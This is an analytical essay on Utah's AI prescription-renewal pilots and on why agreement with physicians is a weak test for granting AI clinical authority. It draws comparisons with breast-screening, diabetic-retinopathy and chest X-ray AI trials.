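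Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later, less favourable data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with a 72% renewal rate unless the two figures have different denominators. Many requests probably failed before the AI made any recommendation, for instance because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up on the identity check. If so, the state's percentages cover only the requests on which the AI made a recommendation.

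With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of drugs can have reached 250 renewals. The drug list has at least nine classes. If each class is a group, advancing all of them takes at least 2,250 renewals. At the same pace, this would take almost three years, even if requests were spread evenly across the groups. Under the original rule, the whole pilot would probably have left phase one already.

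In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every AI recommendation before it went to a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot's first 12 months ended that month, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The state has been checking the company's figures with the help of ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found 13 renewals with safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If these renewals were completed, they make up more than 2% of all completed renewals. An objection that two physicians reach independently is better evidence of an AI error than one physician's disagreement.

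### The medical board's objections

In April, a majority of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board complained that the state had not told it about the agreement beforehand (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It considers renewals a task for licensed practitioners, and several members objected to renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

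The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) stressed in its reply that a licensed physician reviews every phase-one renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't justify phase two, in which a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a physician sees the renewal. If prior physician review makes the pilot safe, the state needs separate evidence that the pilot will stay safe when the review comes later.

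The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Alan Smith, the board's chair, often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. For example, a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The AI asks about new illnesses, but a patient who doesn't know she has an ulcer can't report it.

Access to medical records would help with some of these cases. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show whether the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests, and an escalation rule can't respond to an abnormal result that the system never receives. Utah considered making access to records a condition of the pilot, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's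 *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the AI's information with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a drug. This is the right comparison, since many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, but a patient's regular doctor can usually open her chart.

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, raises two other problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026). She says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone. She also warns of scope creep, in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny.

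Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later phases the AI has decision authority, and the physician may not see the request before the pharmacy fills it. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration, which could make that right hard to use.

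### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has also approved a refill pilot with Legion Health, and on 5 October 2026 it announced three more pilots. Two of the three go beyond refills, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla Health's AI can choose a new acne treatment, and Expect Fitness's AI can draft a plan of pelvic-floor exercises.

| Pilot | Permitted task | What ends full advance review |
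|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | renewing about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions filled in a drug group, and state approval |
| Legion Health | renewing a limited set of drugs | more than 98% agreement over 250 requests |
| August AI | renewing long-term medicines for stable adults | written approval from regulators |
| Nolla Health | prescribing eight acne creams and gels | at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
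| Expect Fitness | planning pelvic-floor therapy | written approval from regulators |

The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to exceed 99% agreement over the next 1,000 requests, which physicians review afterwards. Legion's AI must hand over any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality or mania. It is unclear how far Legion has progressed. All three pilots announced in October start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work before it takes effect.

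A hard stop is a rule that forces the AI to pass a case to a human, such as one for pregnancy or severe acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla began on 5 October, and physicians will check prescriptions for its first 100 patients in advance. Even if 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI misses none of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Far fewer of the first 100 patients will trigger one, so the true rate could be higher still. By the state's own description, a pilot needs "hundreds of cases" before it can advance, which would be safer than 100.

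These pilots also improve on Doctronic's design. For Nolla and Expect Fitness, a severe adverse event or critical system failure immediately pauses autonomous operation and brings back full human review, without anyone having to negotiate it. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI's pilot adds outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

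### Why agreement is a poor gate

An agreement rate treats the physician's answer as correct, so every disagreement counts against the AI. Suppose each case has a right answer, renew or don't renew, and the physician is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

If physicians are right 95% of the time, a perfect AI agrees with them 95% of the time and fails Legion's 98% agreement gate. An AI that is also right 95% of the time agrees with them 90.5% of the time. To pass the gate, an AI would have to make many of the same mistakes as the physicians.

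The gate can also be too easy to pass, because the reviewing physicians see the AI's recommendation and rely on information the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, the AI and the physician may both approve a dangerous combination, and the case would count as agreement. Agreement would be highest if physicians approved renewals without reading them.

In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, officials reported that physician reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Agreement among reviewers is a better standard than a fixed percentage. If errors are independent, an AI less accurate than the physicians would agree with them less often than they agree with each other, and a more accurate one would agree with them more often. But errors aren't independent when everyone relies on the same incomplete patient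 history.

With a sample this small, whether an AI passes depends partly on chance. Requiring more than 98% agreement over 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time, while one with a true rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time. The agreement rate also counts a disagreement over a dangerous interaction the same as one over a blood test that the physician would merely have liked to see.

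Most importantly, the design can't show that a physician was wrong. In the five-month data, physicians overrode 65 of every 720 recommended renewals. Some of those overrides may have prevented a bleed, and others may have left someone without heart medication for a week. The data record both simply as disagreements, so they don't show whether overrides did more good than harm overall.

### What outcome data would settle it

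Utah could follow every patient, including those whose renewal a physician blocked, through pharmacy and hospital records for perhaps 90 days. It could track serious side effects, emergency visits, abnormal blood tests and days without medicine. When the AI and the physician disagreed, a panel with access to the full medical record could judge both decisions without knowing which came from the AI. The panel should also review a random sample of cases in which they agreed, to find mistakes that both made.

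These data would still not show what would have happened under the rejected decision. The state could randomise patients between AI renewal and the usual route, which is easier to defend than ignoring a physician's objection in a particular case. But if one renewal in 1,000 led to serious harm by the usual route, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Even 250 renewals without an injury would be compatible with a true injury rate of 1.2%.

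The pilots are much too small for that, so they will have to rely on more common warning signs, such as overdue blood tests and gaps in treatment. If all the refill pilots used the same definitions, the state could pool their results. It could also give the AI and physicians the same constructed patient cases with hidden hazards. That would at least show which misses more, although constructed cases leave out whatever the designers didn't think of.

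### Breast screening trials

Breast screening has the outcome data that Utah lacks, because a missed cancer often appears before the next screening round. Cancers found between rounds, called interval cancers, are an imperfect measure of misses because some were not visible at screening, but they don't depend on whether the AI agreed with a radiologist.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomised about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, and they could see the AI's score and marks. Kristina Lång and colleagues first analysed the results in 2023, for 80,000 women, to check whether cancer detection was above a minimum set in advance. They published the results on interval cancers in 2026.

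| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by the trial's preset margin. A human still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing the second radiologist on most mammograms but not removing the first. In the prospective study that Allegretto describes, about two thirds of mammograms were not read by any radiologist, but the study didn't randomise women.

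In Germany, Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) compared about 261,000 women screened for breast cancer with AI support and 202,000 screened without it. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and a slightly smaller share of women in the AI group were called back for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so some of the difference could come from that choice, although the researchers adjusted for several known factors.

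### When human readers dismiss an AI's finding

The German software also had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the program prompted her to look again. This happened 3,959 times. The radiologists accepted the prompt 1,077 times, and 204 of the women in those cases had breast cancer. They rejected it the other 2,882 times, and most of those women had no further tests at the time. If even one in 50 of the 2,882 had cancer, the radiologists dismissed about 58 cancers.

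A Swedish study provides a direct comparison of how human arbitrators treat humans and AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI independently read mammograms from more than 55,000 women, and a panel of radiologists discussed every mammogram that any of them had flagged. Karin Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2025 what the panel did when only one reader had raised a concern:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled for tests | Recalled women who had cancer |
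|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Only one radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |

For every 1,000 mammograms flagged by the AI alone, the panel recalled 46 women, about ten of whom (22%) had cancer. For every 1,000 flagged by a single radiologist, it recalled 142 women, about five of whom had cancer. The panel apparently wanted stronger evidence before it acted on a flag from the AI. If it had recalled more of the women flagged by the AI, the cancer rate among those additional women would probably have been below 22%, because the panel had already chosen the most suspicious cases. But even at a much lower rate, the additional recalls could have been a better use of tests than some of those prompted by a radiologist.

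One way to find cancers among the dismissed cases sooner is to give some of those women a better test. In another Swedish trial, Mattie Salim and colleagues (2024) used an AI to select women from among those whose mammograms radiologists had cleared, and offered a random half of them an MRI scan. The scans found 36 cancers among the 559 women who had one (6.4%). The AI also looked for dense tissue that can hide a tumour, so this figure doesn't directly measure bad overrides. But the trial does show that a screening programme can learn whether women it cleared have cancer without acting on every AI alarm.

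In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel rejected more than 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The AI would therefore have appeared to perform poorly if a health service had used agreement with the panel to decide whether to give it more authority.

### Eye tests without an eye doctor

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy from photographs without a clinician interpreting them. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. A staff member at a primary-care clinic takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

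The test is permitted only for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and those who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. These patients need to see an eye specialist whatever the photographs show.

In the trial behind the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten primary-care sites and compared its results for 819 patients with those of a specialist reading centre, rather than those of local doctors. The centre had wider photographs and a second kind of retinal scan. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

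A later study of EyeArt, another autonomous system, shows that agreement with doctors could have been a misleading test for granting authority. Jennifer Lim and colleagues compared the results of EyeArt and ophthalmologists with those of a specialist reading centre. EyeArt detected 96.4% of eyes with more than mild disease, while the ophthalmologists' routine examinations detected 27.7%. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 68.7% of diseased eyes, and EyeArt was right in nearly all of those disagreements. If EyeArt had needed to agree with doctors to gain authority, these correct detections would have counted against it. Ophthalmologists did better on healthy eyes, correctly clearing 99.6% against EyeArt's 88.4%.

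A referral protects a patient only if the patient goes to the appointment. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an examination. But only 64% of the patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist, so the rest received a correct referral that was not followed up.

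### Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays

Since 2022, European rules have allowed a program called ChestLink to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. Radiologists report the rest as usual.

Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the program on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists' readings as the standard. The program could have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays automatically, or about 8% of all the X-rays. It would also have labeled ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding.

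The ten wrong automatic reports would have been less than 1% of all abnormal X-rays, but about one in 13 of the 130 X-rays reported automatically. The second rate would be lower in a healthier population, because the sample had a high share of sick patients. A hospital should still look at the error rate among the cases the AI reports alone, because no human checks those.

The radiologists had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports, although many of those abnormalities were minor. A later Danish study of a different program found that the AI's misses tended to be more serious than the radiologists'. A count of misses would not show this difference, so a hospital would need to classify misses by severity before allowing automatic reports.

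### Few limits on human overrides

All these systems keep the AI to a narrow task and exclude some of the patients most at risk of harm. They have detailed rules for sending cases from the AI to a human, but few for cases where a human rejects a correct answer from the AI. A reviewing physician in Utah can block any renewal in phase one, and the Swedish panel could dismiss any flag, without having to show that such decisions usually help.

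This is reasonable at the start, when the AI's failures are still unfamiliar, but it makes the evidence one-sided. Utah requires companies to track how often the AI misses a hard stop but has no matching gate for how often a physician blocks a safe renewal. The AI can lose authority for its own mistakes, and physicians' mistakes may also delay the handover because they lower the agreement rate.

Escalation should also follow the deferral rules for choosing between human and AI, which send a case to the human only if she is likely to do better. Escalating a Doctronic case makes sense when the patient is missing a blood test, because a physician can order it. If she only rereads the patient's answers, she has no clear advantage over the AI. Utah could have physicians record what they did with each escalated case and whether new information changed the decision. The kinds of cases where escalation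 never led to new information or a different decision would be the safest to transfer to the AI next.

Handing over the easiest cases can also leave the main source of error in place. In the Danish study, 92% of X-rays would still have gone to radiologists, whose reports had missed far more abnormalities than the AI had. ChestLink's warnings would not have solved this, because at its cautious setting it also did not clear 72% of the normal X-rays. Radiologists would have needed a more selective warning and some evidence of when to believe it.
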